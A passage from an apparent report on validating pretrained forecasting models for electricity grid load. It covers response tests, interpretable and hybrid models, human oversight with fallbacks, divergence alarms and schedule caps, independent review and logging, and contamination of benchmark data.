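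*WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) used simulators of power grids, data centres, road traffic and water networks, and added effects of known size. Skill, measured as the improvement over repeating the last value, ranged from 48% to 85% across the models when future inputs repeated values from the history. It fell to between −7% and 50% when the inputs went beyond anything in the history. *CovNovBench* (Pan, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in medical and river data. Across six pretrained forecasters, errors rose in 52 of 54 comparisons when inputs went beyond the history. None of the three studies used real grid demand, so an operator can't use them to work out how large the fault would be on its own grid, but they are a good reason to run the test.

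#### What a response test can miss

Chronos-2 infers the effect of temperature from the history it receives, so passing a test with last January's history doesn't guarantee that it will respond the same way after a mild autumn. Since the test takes seconds, an operator could repeat it with every day-ahead forecast.

A model can also respond to temperature by the right amount for the wrong reason. Cold days in January are also dark, so a model may attribute to cold some of the demand that lighting causes. Its forecast would be fine in January but too high during a cold spell in late March. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026) tested four pretrained forecasters on synthetic data in which a hidden factor influenced both the input and the outcome. All four models' responses to the input included some of the hidden factor's influence, and for three of them, including Chronos-2,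 the immediate response was more distorted than that of an ordinary regression. Giving Chronos-2 the hidden factor as an input removed only about 40% of the distortion. A validator can look for this error by repeating the temperature test with histories from different seasons.

Changing one input at a time also misses failures caused by combinations. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) uses the example of Winter Storm Uri, when record heating demand, frozen power plants and sensor failures coincided. A model might respond correctly to cold when its load history is complete but fail when half the meters stop reporting. Validators would have to test that combination separately.

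### Models that people can read

A stricter rule would allow only models whose workings people can inspect directly. The usual candidate is a generalized additive model, which adds up separate curves for temperature, hour, type of day and other inputs. An expert can look at each curve and object to it. The method in *Interactive Generalized Additive Model and Its Applications in Electric Load Forecasting* also lets experts require that a curve rise, fall or bend a certain way over a given range. It assumes that experts usually know the shape of the curve but not the exact megawatts.

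Readable models can be much less accurate. In the week-ahead test on TransnetBW's load, linear regression had an RMSE of 553.7 MW, about twice that of the ordinary Transformer. Readable models aren't necessarily more accurate in new conditions either. An expert can see what a straight line will predict at −15°C, but the prediction may still be wrong. In the simulator tests by Ashok and colleagues, simple regression models lost the most skill when inputs went outside the familiar range, with linear regression's skill falling from 49% to −7%.

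Hybrid models try to keep the readable part where it matters most. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (2026) describes one that measures the need for heating as

heating input = max(15.5°C − temperature, 0)

and smooths it over recent hours. A readable formula turns this into load, and decision trees then correct the remaining errors. Decision trees can't follow a trend beyond their training data, so the formula has to handle record cold. Between −4.5°C and −14.5°C the heating input grows from 20 to 30, and the heating part of the forecast grows by half even if the training data contained nothing so cold. This would still have been too little during Elliott wherever resistance heating made the true curve steeper.

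Another option is to build expert knowledge into the training of an opaque model. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) describes a group of neural networks whose training penalized forecasts that departed from a U-shaped curve of demand against temperature or changed implausibly fast. Together, the penalties reduced the RMSE in extreme events by 14.7%, from 1,861 MW to about 1,590 MW. The networks are no easier to interpret than before, but their forecasts are more likely to respond plausibly to cold.

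A readable model can be useful even if the operator never uses its forecasts for planning. Once experts have approved its temperature curve, the validator can use that curve as the expected answer in the response test on Chronos-2.

### Who needs which explanation

Validators have weeks to decide whether to adopt a model. They need response tests over many histories, with the expected curves and permitted deviations fixed beforehand. A year of SHAP values is also useful because it can reveal behavior that nobody thought to test. SHAPformer's explanations showed that the model treated low demand as normal for December and raised its forecast for ordinary working days. Hertel and colleagues had not expected this, though they found it plausible given the long holiday season. A validator who saw it would know to test a cold working week in early December, and the average error would not have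 revealed the need for that test.

Control-room staff have only minutes, so a five-second explanation is fast enough, and six minutes may be acceptable for a day-ahead forecast. But if the explanation is seven numbers in megawatts, busy staff must still do most of the interpretation themselves. It would help them more to know which inputs had changed since the previous forecast, and what the model would predict if tomorrow were three degrees colder. On January 7, the most useful message would have been that the forecast relied heavily on a public holiday, along with what the forecast would be if that day were left out.

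After a failure, investigators need to reproduce the forecast, which requires the exact inputs and model version. SHAP values can suggest where to look, but they can also mislead. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, an irrelevant input can receive more weight than a relevant one. Load forecasting models don't have yes-or-no inputs and outputs, so the proof shows only that the method can go wrong in principle. Investigators can get a firmer answer by correcting one suspect input and running the model again. If the error disappears when they replace an outdated temperature forecast, they have probably found the cause. Some failures have nothing to do with how the model uses its inputs. When a supplier's software update set the forecasts for 34 Australian wind and solar farms to zero, the explanation was in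 the supplier's release records.

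## Third view: keep people in charge and limit what the forecast can do

Supporters of the third view doubt that any test can make a pretrained forecasting model safe. Accuracy scores and response tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to try, and a bad software release can ruin the forecasts of a model that passed both. These supporters would use the model's forecasts as advice, keep trained staff who can overrule them, and limit the harm a wrong forecast can do before anyone notices.

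Control rooms already work this way to some extent. According to CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), all independent system operators let staff adjust the inputs and outputs of their market models. ERCOT describes machine learning as decision support that gives its operators recommendations. Under the third view, this practice would be a condition for using a pretrained forecaster.

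### What the industry's guidance recommends

*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) reports lessons from several years of experiments at PJM. One is that AI does not remove the need for human judgment, because the grid produces situations no model has seen. During a violent windstorm in 2022, PJM had 16 transmission lines or other facilities out of service and ordered a utility to cut off customers as a precaution. PJM had designed its tools for one overloaded element at a time. Its engineers later developed a method that handles several at once. The method passed their tests, but PJM staff suggested in an internal discussion that an operator would still have to verify each plan.

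The paper is most useful on staffing. Walter and colleagues write that a model can lose accuracy so gradually that it is hard to tell when to retrain it or switch to a backup, and that alarms help only if somebody is free to respond. A volunteer team at PJM built a model of the power flowing to and from neighbouring grids. It performed very well at some of the borders, but PJM dropped it because nobody had the job of maintaining it. PJM also ended a project that could flag unusual demand as a storm crossed the area, because the flags gave staff no guidance on how to respond.

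CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group on AI in grid operation in 2022. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* reports that the group surveyed 109 people in 26 countries, 58 of them from system operators, and finished its work in mid-2024. CIGRE points to worries about over-reliance on AI in financial markets and warns that with less human oversight, people may understand less about the effects of AI-driven decisions, but it doesn't want operators to avoid the technology. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024), which the group's convenor co-wrote, calls for faster development with high standards of testing and safety. NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations also favoured human oversight.

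Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), at America's National Renewable Energy Laboratory, take a similar position on generative AI, a term they use broadly enough to include transformers that forecast load. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* calls for rigorous testing, validation and human oversight. It also presents utilities' reduced dependence on AI experts as an advantage, since they can concentrate on the outputs. That is hard to reconcile with human oversight, because a utility with fewer AI experts has fewer people who can tell when to overrule the model.

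*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* gives more specific advice for computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Nine security agencies from seven countries published it, led by CISA in the United States and ASD's ACSC in Australia. The guidance is voluntary, and NSA (2025), one of the nine, announced it on December 3, 2025. The agencies advise owners to set thresholds for returning to a system without AI, plan how they would bypass or replace the AI, and define safe operating bounds. They urge particular caution where AI directly influences control, since a problem can escalate before operators know about it.

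How this warning applies depends on how long staff have to check a forecast. They have hours to question a day-ahead demand forecast. But when the Australian supplier's faulty update set 34 farms' forecasts to zero, frequency left its normal band seven minutes later. A person can't be the main safeguard at that speed, so any limits on a five-minute forecast have to work automatically.

### A fallback from a different method

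The first limit is an independent, simpler forecast that staff can switch to immediately. It has to be running already, as AEMO's was in Australia, because staff will not have time to find, load and update a fallback during an emergency.

It also has to be independent enough of the first forecast that the two are unlikely to fail together. A second pretrained forecaster from another company may have learned from the same public datasets. A locally trained model avoids that problem, but a bad temperature file will still spoil both forecasts if both models read it. Ideally, the operator would use a different method, a different weather supplier and separate computers.

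A little algebra shows why. Split each forecast's error into a part *c* that both share and a part of its own:

error of new forecast = *c* + *a*

error of older forecast = *c* + *b*

difference between the forecasts = *a* − *b*

Comparing two forecasts hides any error they share. If both are 3,000 MW too low for the same reason, they will agree closely and look reassuring. Forecasting teams with different models made this kind of shared error during Winter Storm Elliott. Comparison is therefore a good way to find a broken data feed or a fault in one model, but it is poor at revealing gaps in everyone's understanding of demand in record cold.

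### A divergence alarm, worked in megawatts

A divergence alarm goes off when the new forecast and the fallback differ by more than a set amount. The operator can use a year of shadow operation to choose that amount. Suppose that during that year the two forecasts of the evening peak differed by more than 600 MW on 18 days. On five of those days the new forecast missed by more than 600 MW, on seven the fallback did, and on six neither did. On three other days both missed by more than 600 MW in the same direction, but an alarm set at 600 MW would not have gone off because the forecasts were too close to each other.

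With a threshold of 600 MW, staff would get an alarm about every three weeks, and two alarms in three would point to a large error in one of the forecasts. The alarm would catch five of the new forecaster's eight large misses. A threshold of 300 MW might catch another, but staff would soon clear the alarm without looking if it went off twice a week. CISA and ASD's ACSC list erroneous alarms among the risks of AI because they distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

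Suppose at 10:00 on a Tuesday the new forecast for Wednesday's peak is 11,500 MW and the older one is 12,400 MW. The 900 MW gap sets off the alarm. The slowest plants need their start orders by 15:00, so staff have five hours.

Staff first plan for the higher figure, 12,400 MW. They then check when each input arrived, whether the meters are reporting and whether the holiday flag is right. They find that the temperature file is Monday's, because Tuesday's never arrived, and that its temperatures for Wednesday are five degrees too high. With the right file, the new forecast rises to 12,250 MW. The gap falls to 150 MW, the alarm clears, and staff record the cause.

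On another day they might find nothing wrong. They could ask a meteorologist, look at the last comparable day, and rerun the model without a suspicious input. If they still have no explanation at 15:00, they have to decide whether to start another 900 MW of plants. Suppose starting the plants and keeping them running costs $90,000. If the operator doesn't start them and the older forecast is right, buying 900 MW for two hours would cost $1.8 million at Santee Cooper's worst-day price of about $1,000 a megawatt-hour. Leaving reserves aside, the extra plants are worth starting if the older forecast has more than a 5% chance of being right. The operator can do this calculation in advance and write the answer into its procedures, so that the person on duty doesn't have to argue for it.

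### A cap on how far the schedule can move

Staff can miss an alarm, so a cap limits the damage when they do. It lets the new forecast move the schedule only a certain distance from where the older forecast would have put it. If the operator allows *L* megawatts downward and *U* megawatts upward,

schedule = older + min(*U*, max(−*L*, new − older)).

With *L* = 300 and *U* = 900, the invented grid would get these schedules:

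| Situation | Older forecast (MW) | New forecast (MW) | Schedule (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 12,400 | 12,250 | 12,250 |
| Out-of-date temperature file | 12,400 | 11,500 | 12,100 |
| Software fault | 12,400 | 0 | 12,100 |
| Cold that only the new model anticipates | 12,400 | 14,000 | 13,300 |

The cap prevents the new forecaster from lowering the schedule to more than 300 MW below the older forecast, however badly the forecaster fails. Operators can rely on this limit without understanding the model, which makes the cap attractive when the model is opaque.

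In the last row, the new model is right about the cold, and the cap leaves the schedule 700 MW short. The cap limits harm only relative to the older forecast, which may itself be wrong. PJM's forecast was about 9,000 MW too low on the first evening of Elliott, and a tight cap would have blocked almost all of a correct warning. The upward limit should therefore be generous, and a shift supervisor should be able to lift it after a quick check.

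For wind and solar, the upward limit would usually be tighter, although the Australian fault shows that a forecast far too low can also cause trouble. In five-minute dispatch, a cap could limit how far the combined forecast for many farms falls below their latest measured output, since 34 farms rarely stop all at once. The cap would have to allow for real drops, such as when a cloud bank moves in fast or a storm makes turbines shut down.

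### Extra reserve in the first seasons

Even after several weeks of live use, a new forecaster's record of errors can mislead. Suppose the operator wants its reserve to cover the 95th percentile of shortfalls and uses the largest one seen so far as its guide. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* evenings reached the true 95th percentile is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

After 20 evenings the chance is 64%, and it takes 59 evenings to reach 95%. A winter has about 90 evenings, but those in the same cold spell tend to have similar errors, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated evenings. A winter's record is also of little use for judging how well the model will forecast air conditioning demand in July. These are the reasons to hold extra reserve until the forecaster has been through each season once.

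The operator can use the cap to decide how much extra reserve to hold. If the new forecast can lower the schedule by at most 300 MW, an extra 300 MW of reserve leaves the operator with at least as much capacity as it would have had before. In that first year, the operator would give up much of the saving it hoped for and would mainly gain a record of the forecast's errors.

After that, a fixed addition is probably wasteful. CAISO can order additional plants after its day-ahead market to cover uncertainty in net load. In 2025 it covered the 97.5th percentile of uncertainty on 4% of days, the 75th on 11% and the 50th on 33%, and added nothing on the other 52%. CAISO's market monitor concluded that a planned reserve product with a much higher standing target may buy far too much in most hours. But choosing the amount day by day requires knowing which days are risky, and nobody knows that yet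 for a new forecaster.

### Do people catch bad forecasts?

All of this relies on staff to recognise bad forecasts. California has an unusually detailed record of staff changing load forecasts by hand. CAISO's operators can raise or lower the forecast used in each stage of the real-time market. In 2025, they raised the forecast for 18:00 to 19:00 by an average of about 1,400 MW in the 15-minute market and about 430 MW in the five-minute market.

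Correcting errors is only one reason operators adjust the forecast. They also raise it to make the software keep spare plants ready for the steep evening climb in net load. If they had expected 1,400 MW more demand, most of the adjustment should have remained in the five-minute market, unless the forecast had caught up by then. Much of it was probably meant to secure extra reserve. The adjustment also contributed to higher prices in the 15-minute market.

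No other area in the western real-time market used adjustments nearly this much in the 15-minute runs, so the practice may be as much local custom as necessity. The size of the adjustments also changes quickly. The largest average morning adjustment rose from about 70 MW in 2024 to about 770 MW in 2025, while the evening peak adjustment fell by about 400 MW. In January 2026, CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026) credited better market processes with reducing manual adjustments and lowering costs, which fits the evening decrease but not the morning increase.

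Staff do seem to have made some of the changes because they noticed trouble. Most of the midday adjustments of 2,500 MW or more came on March 14 and 15, when plants departed from their schedules and solar output was unusually low. Many of the largest evening adjustments came during a record heat wave in late May. But the size of an adjustment isn't evidence that it improved the forecast. To find out, an operator has to keep the original forecast, score both versions against actual demand, and have staff record whether they expected higher demand or just wanted spare capacity.

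Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) did this kind of scoring outside the power sector in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, using more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies. Adjustments by staff improved average accuracy in three of them. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often did harm. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it, which the researchers attributed to optimism about sales. That result may not apply in a control room, where people raise forecasts out of caution. The result for small changes seems more transferable. People usually make a large change because they know something the model doesn't, such as a factory closing, whereas a small one may be mostly a reaction to noise. An operator could reasonably require a written reason for every override and discourage those below, say, 1% of load.

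Evidence on over-reliance is less encouraging. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave volunteers a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events the aid did not report, and followed its wrong advice even when other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the wider research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that both experts and beginners make such errors, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent them. A better forecasting model could make this problem worse, since staff who have seen 300 good forecasts in a row have little reason to examine the next one.

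People can also trust a model too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people lost confidence in a statistical forecaster faster than in a human one after seeing both make the same mistake. After one morning of bad forecasts from a new model, operators might overrule it for months and lose the accuracy that justified buying it.

### Time, information and authority

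A supporter of the third view can accept these findings but argue that they count only against weak oversight. A rule that merely requires a person to be present will achieve little. In 2011 the Imperial Irrigation District had an operator on duty and a correct warning on a screen, and still lost its transformers. A rule can instead specify what that person must have, as the EU AI Act's article on human oversight begins to do.

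The schedule has to give staff time to investigate an alarm before the last start order goes out. This requires having the forecast ready early enough and keeping somebody on the shift free to investigate.

To have grounds for disagreeing with the forecast, staff need to see the fallback beside it, the age of every input, and what has changed since the last run. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training people to check AI outputs against other sensors. For a demand forecast, a planner could take a few minutes to write down an expected peak, based on the weather and a similar past day, before looking at the model's forecast, so that the model can't influence the estimate.

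Authority means the person on duty can switch to the fallback without asking permission, and will not get into trouble for a reasonable decision that turns out to be unnecessary. If a manager later complains about the $90,000 spent on extra plants, the next planner will hesitate to switch.

An operator can also test its staff much as it tests its models. Trainers could plant faulty forecasts in a simulator, some with stale temperatures and some that are simply too low, mix them with good ones and count how many the staff catch. If a shift catches all of 20 faults, the operator can be 95% confident that the shift's true detection rate for faults of that kind is at least 86%, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. If the shift catches only eight, the operator needs a tighter cap. People try harder when they know they are in an exercise, so the detection rate in real operations is probably lower, but the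 test would still be better evidence than an organisation chart showing that a person reviews the forecasts.

### Keeping the older forecast and its team

Much of the appeal of a pretrained forecaster is that it needs less local work. After two good years, a finance department will ask why the operator still pays for the older model and the people who maintain it. If the operator cuts both, the alarm will have no second forecast, the cap will have no reference point, and staff will have no other model to switch to.

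Leaving the old model running without its team only delays this, because a local model goes out of date. Walter and colleagues give the example of spring 2020, when pandemic restrictions cut PJM's weekday peaks by 10.4% on average. A fallback that nobody had refitted would have forecast far too much demand, and its own error would have set off the alarm every day.

Staff skills also fade. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. PJM lost a good interchange forecast simply because it had no one to maintain the model. An operator that wants the protection of the third view therefore has to fund a small forecasting team indefinitely, refit the fallback on a fixed timetable, and use the fallback to set the schedule for a few ordinary days each season so that staff know how to work with it.

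## Fourth view: require independent review, records and control of updates

Supporters of the fourth view want independent reviewers to check the safeguards, because under the third view the company that chose the forecaster also runs all of them. Its staff set the alarm threshold and the cap, and decide whether an update is big enough to test. They may do this well, but people who have spent a year introducing a model have reasons to want it to succeed.

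A regulator can require that someone who neither built nor bought the model has tested it, that the operator records every version, and that no update goes live untested. Supporters of this view don't expect the regulator to judge individual forecasts, because an operator issues new ones all day and the regulator's staff have neither the time nor the local knowledge to assess tomorrow's peak demand.

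ERCOT's miscalculated reserve requirements of 2026 are a good argument for such a check. The market monitor had disputed the method's assumptions and the Texas regulator had approved the method, but the mistake stayed in place for nearly seven months. Reading a description of the method would not have been enough to find it, but a reviewer who rebuilt the table of errors from the original forecasts and meter readings probably would have.

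### How US bank supervisors treat models

Banks have worked under rules of this kind for longer than grid operators have. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance that banks and their service providers had relied on heavily, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The current text is in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

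A bank starts with an inventory of the models it uses or is developing. It then ranks them by materiality, which depends on what a model is for and how much the bank's decisions rely on it. The most material models get the most thorough review.

Validation normally comes before first use. Reviewers examine the model's design, including its assumptions, its data and the developer's own tests, and compare its predictions with what happened. Monitoring continues after launch because customers and markets change. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, the supervisors suggest limiting its use or watching it more closely.

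The supervisors call the reviewers' role "effective challenge", which requires enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get it changed. They don't require a separate validation department, since they think the rigour of a review matters more than which department does it. A grid regulator might want to be stricter, because at a small operator the only people who understand the forecasting model may be the ones who chose it.

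Opaque models can pass the design review. When reviewers can't usefully assess a model's theory, the supervisors suggest using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others. For a load forecaster, response tests and a locally trained benchmark would serve the same purpose.

The supervisors say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

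According to KPMG (2026), it applies to AI models but excludes generative and agentic AI, on which the supervisors plan to request information. Pretrained forecasters are close to the boundary of generative AI. Chronos-2 returns numerical estimates, as a traditional statistical model does, but Choi and colleagues count transformers that forecast load as generative AI. WeatherNext 2 is closer to generative AI than Chronos-2 because it generates hundreds of weather scenarios. A grid rule would have to name pretrained forecasters explicitly to keep operators and suppliers from arguing about whether it covers them.

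### Reviewing a model that someone else built

The bank supervisors accept that a supplier may withhold its code, data or methods. They still expect the bank to learn what it can about the model's design and development data, have the model validated, and keep comparing its output with actual outcomes. A bank that customises the model should document and justify the changes. For a forecasting model, these would include fine-tuning.

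How much a reviewer can check in a pretrained forecaster depends mostly on whether the weights are available. With a downloaded model, the reviewer can compute a checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes, and use it to confirm that the operator is running the file that passed the tests.

| Review task | Weights open, training data partly disclosed | Supplier's service only |
|---|---|---|
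| Confirm the version in use | Compare checksums | Rely on the supplier's label and watch for changed outputs |
| Repeat an old forecast | Possible if the operator saved the inputs and software | Possible only while the supplier keeps that version |
| Test the response to cold, holidays or missing data | Possible in private | Possible, but the supplier receives the test data |
| Exclude contamination | Test on data newer than the weights | Run a live trial |
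| Trace a forecast to particular training data | Not possible | Not possible |
| Test an update before it goes live | Possible | Possible only if the contract provides for it |

Open weights therefore make up for some of the missing information about training data. Weights published in 2025 can't have been trained on demand from 2026, so a test on 2026 data is clean even if the developer's list of datasets is vague. A good score on 2024 data is less trustworthy because the model may have been trained on that data.

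The reviewer also needs a statement of what the model is for. The bank supervisors recommend that development begin with one, but the developers of a pretrained forecaster didn't have a particular grid in mind, so the operator has to write it, naming the series, lead times and quantiles it will use. Without the statement, staff could take a model approved for intraday updates, the task at which Chronos-2 did best in the German benchmark, and use it for the day-ahead schedule.

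With a hosted model, the operator can detect unannounced updates by sending the same test inputs every night. It might save 200 input histories, several of them from cold spells. At the 66 milliseconds per forecast that Hertel and colleagues measured for Chronos-2, the whole set takes about 13 seconds, plus the time to send the data. If the model has not changed, the forecasts should match those from the previous night apart from rounding. If any forecast differs by more than 0.1%, the operator switches to the fallback and calls the supplier. This test may detect a change up to a day late, and it misses any change that affects only inputs unlike the 200.

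A contract can do better by obliging the supplier to attach a version number to each forecast, announce updates in advance and keep the old version running for several weeks. If a supplier refused these terms, a supporter of the fourth view would let staff read its forecasts but not use them to set the schedule.

### Testing updates before they go live

The operator should treat any change to the model, its inputs or its settings as an update. Like new weights, a different supplier of temperature data, a new software library or a shorter input history can change the forecast.

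To test an update, the operator runs the old and new versions on the same saved inputs, including those from the worst days on record. Someone outside the team that made the change compares the results and decides whether to go ahead. If approved, the new version runs in shadow operation, then takes over forecasting for a small part of the grid before the rest, while the old version stays ready.

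Releasing the update in stages would have limited the Australian failure of August 2025. The surplus was about 1,550 MW across 34 farms, an average of roughly 46 MW each. If the supplier had updated two farms first, the surplus would have been about 90 MW, and someone who knew nothing about neural networks could have questioned a solar forecast of zero at noon. Under the fourth view, a farm would need to run at least a short comparison even where AEMO lets it add a new model behind an accepted forecast without a separate trial.

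Overly strict review requirements would also do harm. The benchmark team in Germany retrained its local models every month, and an operator that needed a full review each time might retrain less often and let its model go out of date. A sensible rule would allow automatic tests for scheduled retraining that uses the same design and data sources, and keep human review for a new model, supplier or type of input. If a fault needs an urgent fix, the operator can use the fallback while testing the fix.

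### What a log has to hold

In October 2026, Utility Dive quoted an expert who thought that most utilities couldn't work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done with it, and why. The summary of the article, by Wilden (2026), *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, attributes the remark only to "one expert", so a reader can't tell whether the expert sells audit tools. The remark is also an impression rather than a count of utilities.

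Two surveys cover these practices, but both come from companies that sell related services. Grant Thornton, a consultancy, found in 2026 that 17% of energy leaders considered their organisations ready for an independent audit of AI governance. In a survey by the software company Kiteworks, 41% of energy and utility respondents had audit trails for data governance, and 18% monitored their models for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. Neither survey is specific to load forecasting, for which operators such as ERCOT and AEMO already keep and score their forecasts. Their records of inputs and manual changes are more likely to have gaps.

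Eric Swidey describes how such gaps arise in a Utility Dive opinion piece about security software. By the time an auditor asks about a decision, he writes, the owner may have retrained the model three times, and the weights that produced the decision no longer exist. He wants utilities to make the record at the moment of the decision and store it so that nobody can alter it. Swidey has a commercial interest, since his company sells AI decision frameworks to regulated businesses, but his argument is sound and applies directly to a hosted forecaster that the supplier updates.

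The most useful utility document on the subject is a set of slides from Duke Energy for the US nuclear regulator. Duke proposed an "audit packet" with snapshots of the data, checksums for the model and its input features, a fixed software environment, and records of retraining approvals and rollbacks. The proposal was a draft for discussion about nuclear plants, but most of it suits a forecasting model. In the earlier example, an out-of-date temperature file made the forecast for Wednesday's peak too low. A complete log for that case might look like this:

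| Item | Entry for the invented forecast |
|---|---|
| Model version | Checksum of the weights, software version, length of history |
| Inputs with time stamps | Load readings up to Tuesday 09:00, temperature file issued on Monday, holiday flag set to "no" |
| Output | 11,500 MW at 10:00 on Tuesday, with all quantiles |
| Human change | Planner replaced the temperature file at 10:40, new forecast 12,250 MW, reason recorded |
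| Decision | Schedule set at 12,250 MW, with the time and the name of the person who approved it |

The log has to hold the inputs as they were when the model ran. Grid companies correct meter readings later, and an investigator who reran the model on corrected data would get a different forecast and perhaps miss the fault. A history of 8,192 hourly values each for load and three covariates takes about 0.26 MB, so saving the full history with every hourly forecast would take about 2.3 GB a year.

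Reconstruction should also be easier for a forecasting model than for many other AI systems. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) attributes the difficulty of reconstruction partly to models that can give different answers to the same input. Chronos-2 computes its quantiles in one pass without random draws, so the same weights, software and inputs should give nearly the same numbers. If a weather model draws random scenarios, the operator has to save them.

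Even a complete log won't show why the model produced a forecast, but investigators can use it to rerun the forecast with one input corrected. The planner has to write down their own reasons at the time, because nobody can recompute them a year later.

### Would it make the grid safer?

Critics expect this approach to produce paperwork rather than better forecasts. An operator could have a perfect inventory and a signed validation report and still underestimate demand by thousands of megawatts on the coldest night in a decade. The bank guidance offers little evidence against this objection. It cites supervisory experience and industry feedback, not a comparison of banks with and without independent reviewers, and it acknowledges that serious model risk can remain after rigorous validation.

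The best reply is to regulate what reviewers do instead of what they file. A reviewer could pick five past days at random and ask the operator to recreate the forecasts. If the results differ by more than rounding error, the log is inadequate. Reviewers should also run their own tests and have the power to stop a release. A regulator could then ask how often they had used that power, because a team that has approved every update for five years may have been lucky or may not be checking carefully.

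Grid operators can also rely less on documents than banks do, because an operator can score 8,760 hourly forecasts a year, while a bank may wait years to learn whether its borrowers repay. Operators hardly need outside reviewers to judge ordinary accuracy. Independent reviewers are most valuable for conditions missing from the scored forecasts, such as extreme cold or a faulty update.

For a small utility, these requirements could cost more than they are worth. The bank supervisors let smaller institutions do less, and a grid regulator could similarly scale the requirements by the number of megawatts a forecast can move. A model that helps one town buy power would need a short test and a log, while one that sets the schedule for a whole region would need a full review. Under this rule, limiting a forecast's influence would reduce the paperwork as well as the risk.

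But errors at small utilities can add up. If fifty utilities with peaks of 200 MW each use the same model, and it underestimates demand by 10% on the same cold morning, the region is 1,000 MW short. The bank supervisors ask each bank to consider aggregate risk, meaning the chance that shared data, assumptions or methods make several models fail together. No single utility can see this risk across a region, but a regulator that collected every utility's inventory could. Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* that the state's regulator has begun to examine utilities' use of AI.

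Qualified reviewers may be the scarcest resource. They must understand both neural networks and power systems, and ERCOT has said that few of its staff are ready to build machine learning models. Requiring independence shrinks the pool further because it excludes whoever built or bought the model. Participants in a report by Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative and industry groups, including the research consortium EPRI, named validation and workforce readiness among the conditions for utilities to adopt AI.

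Utilities could share much of the work. One laboratory could test how each new version of a popular model responds to cold, how it handles missing data and how often outcomes fall within its forecast ranges. If that cost $300,000, fifty utilities would pay $6,000 each. Each utility would still have to test the model on its own demand, since results differ so much between grids, but a small team could do that with a standard set of scripts. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has tried shared review on a smaller scale. Its *AI Reg Lab* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the regulator brought an energy company and its technology partner together with Ofgem staff and independent experts to examine a use of AI.

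A shared laboratory could also hold unpublished demand records from many grids, which no developer could have used for training. This works best with downloadable models, because testing a hosted model requires sending the records to its supplier, and the laboratory can't be sure they are still secret afterward. To test hosted models, it would need either a contract that forbids the supplier to keep the records or new records for every test.

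## Do test scores carry over to live operation?

The first view relies on accuracy scores from past data, which are useful only if the model performs about as well in live operation. Accuracy testing can provide most of the validation in that case, but otherwise operators also need the explanations, limits and reviews described in the other three views.

A test on past data can overstate live accuracy if the model was trained on the values it is tested on, or if the test used better weather data than an operator would have. Accuracy can also fall later, when the grid or the model changes.

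### Training data that overlaps with the test

System operators publish their load and price data. Researchers copy these data into public collections for comparing forecasting methods, and developers of pretrained forecasters train their models on the same collections.

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traces the datasets behind 22 pretrained models. Of 401 datasets, only 6% had never been used to train any model. A typical example is a set of Australian electricity demand records, which the developers of Lag-Llama and Timer used for training and those of Chronos and TimesFM used to test zero-shot accuracy. Each use is legitimate by itself, but nobody can use these records to compare the four models fairly.

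Checking dataset names is not enough to rule out an overlap. One collection contains part of the Australian data twice, the second time under another name and with the values divided by 1,000. *It's TIME* (2026) adds that leaked series are harder to find than leaked text, because a reader can't recognise a column of numbers by its meaning.

A model can also benefit from related data recorded during the test period. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment on public transport in Madrid in which researchers kept all metro ridership out of the training data. The model's MAE on metro ridership was 439 when the bus, train and road records ended before the test period, and 248, or 43% lower, when they ran through it. Demand records from a neighbouring grid could help a load forecaster in the same way.

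Almost all the Madrid training data was closely related to the metro, which is nearly the worst case. In Meyer and colleagues' own experiment on the 2020 stock market crash, only seven of the 484 series were related, but the overlap still reduced the error during the crash by about 12%.

#### Old and new electricity prices

In *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*, Pan and Ezzat (2026) looked for signs of contamination in the power sector. They tested four pretrained models, each with and without covariates, on two sets of electricity prices. The first set came from a 2014 forecasting competition and has been public for years. The second came from 2025 and, according to the developers' disclosures, is newer than the real data used to train Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5.

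TOTO 1.0 without covariates was the best of the eight versions on the old prices. On the new prices it ranked sixth, with an average error 21% higher than that of the leader, Chronos-2 with covariates. TOTO's training data includes private records whose dates its developer has not disclosed, so contamination could explain the drop.

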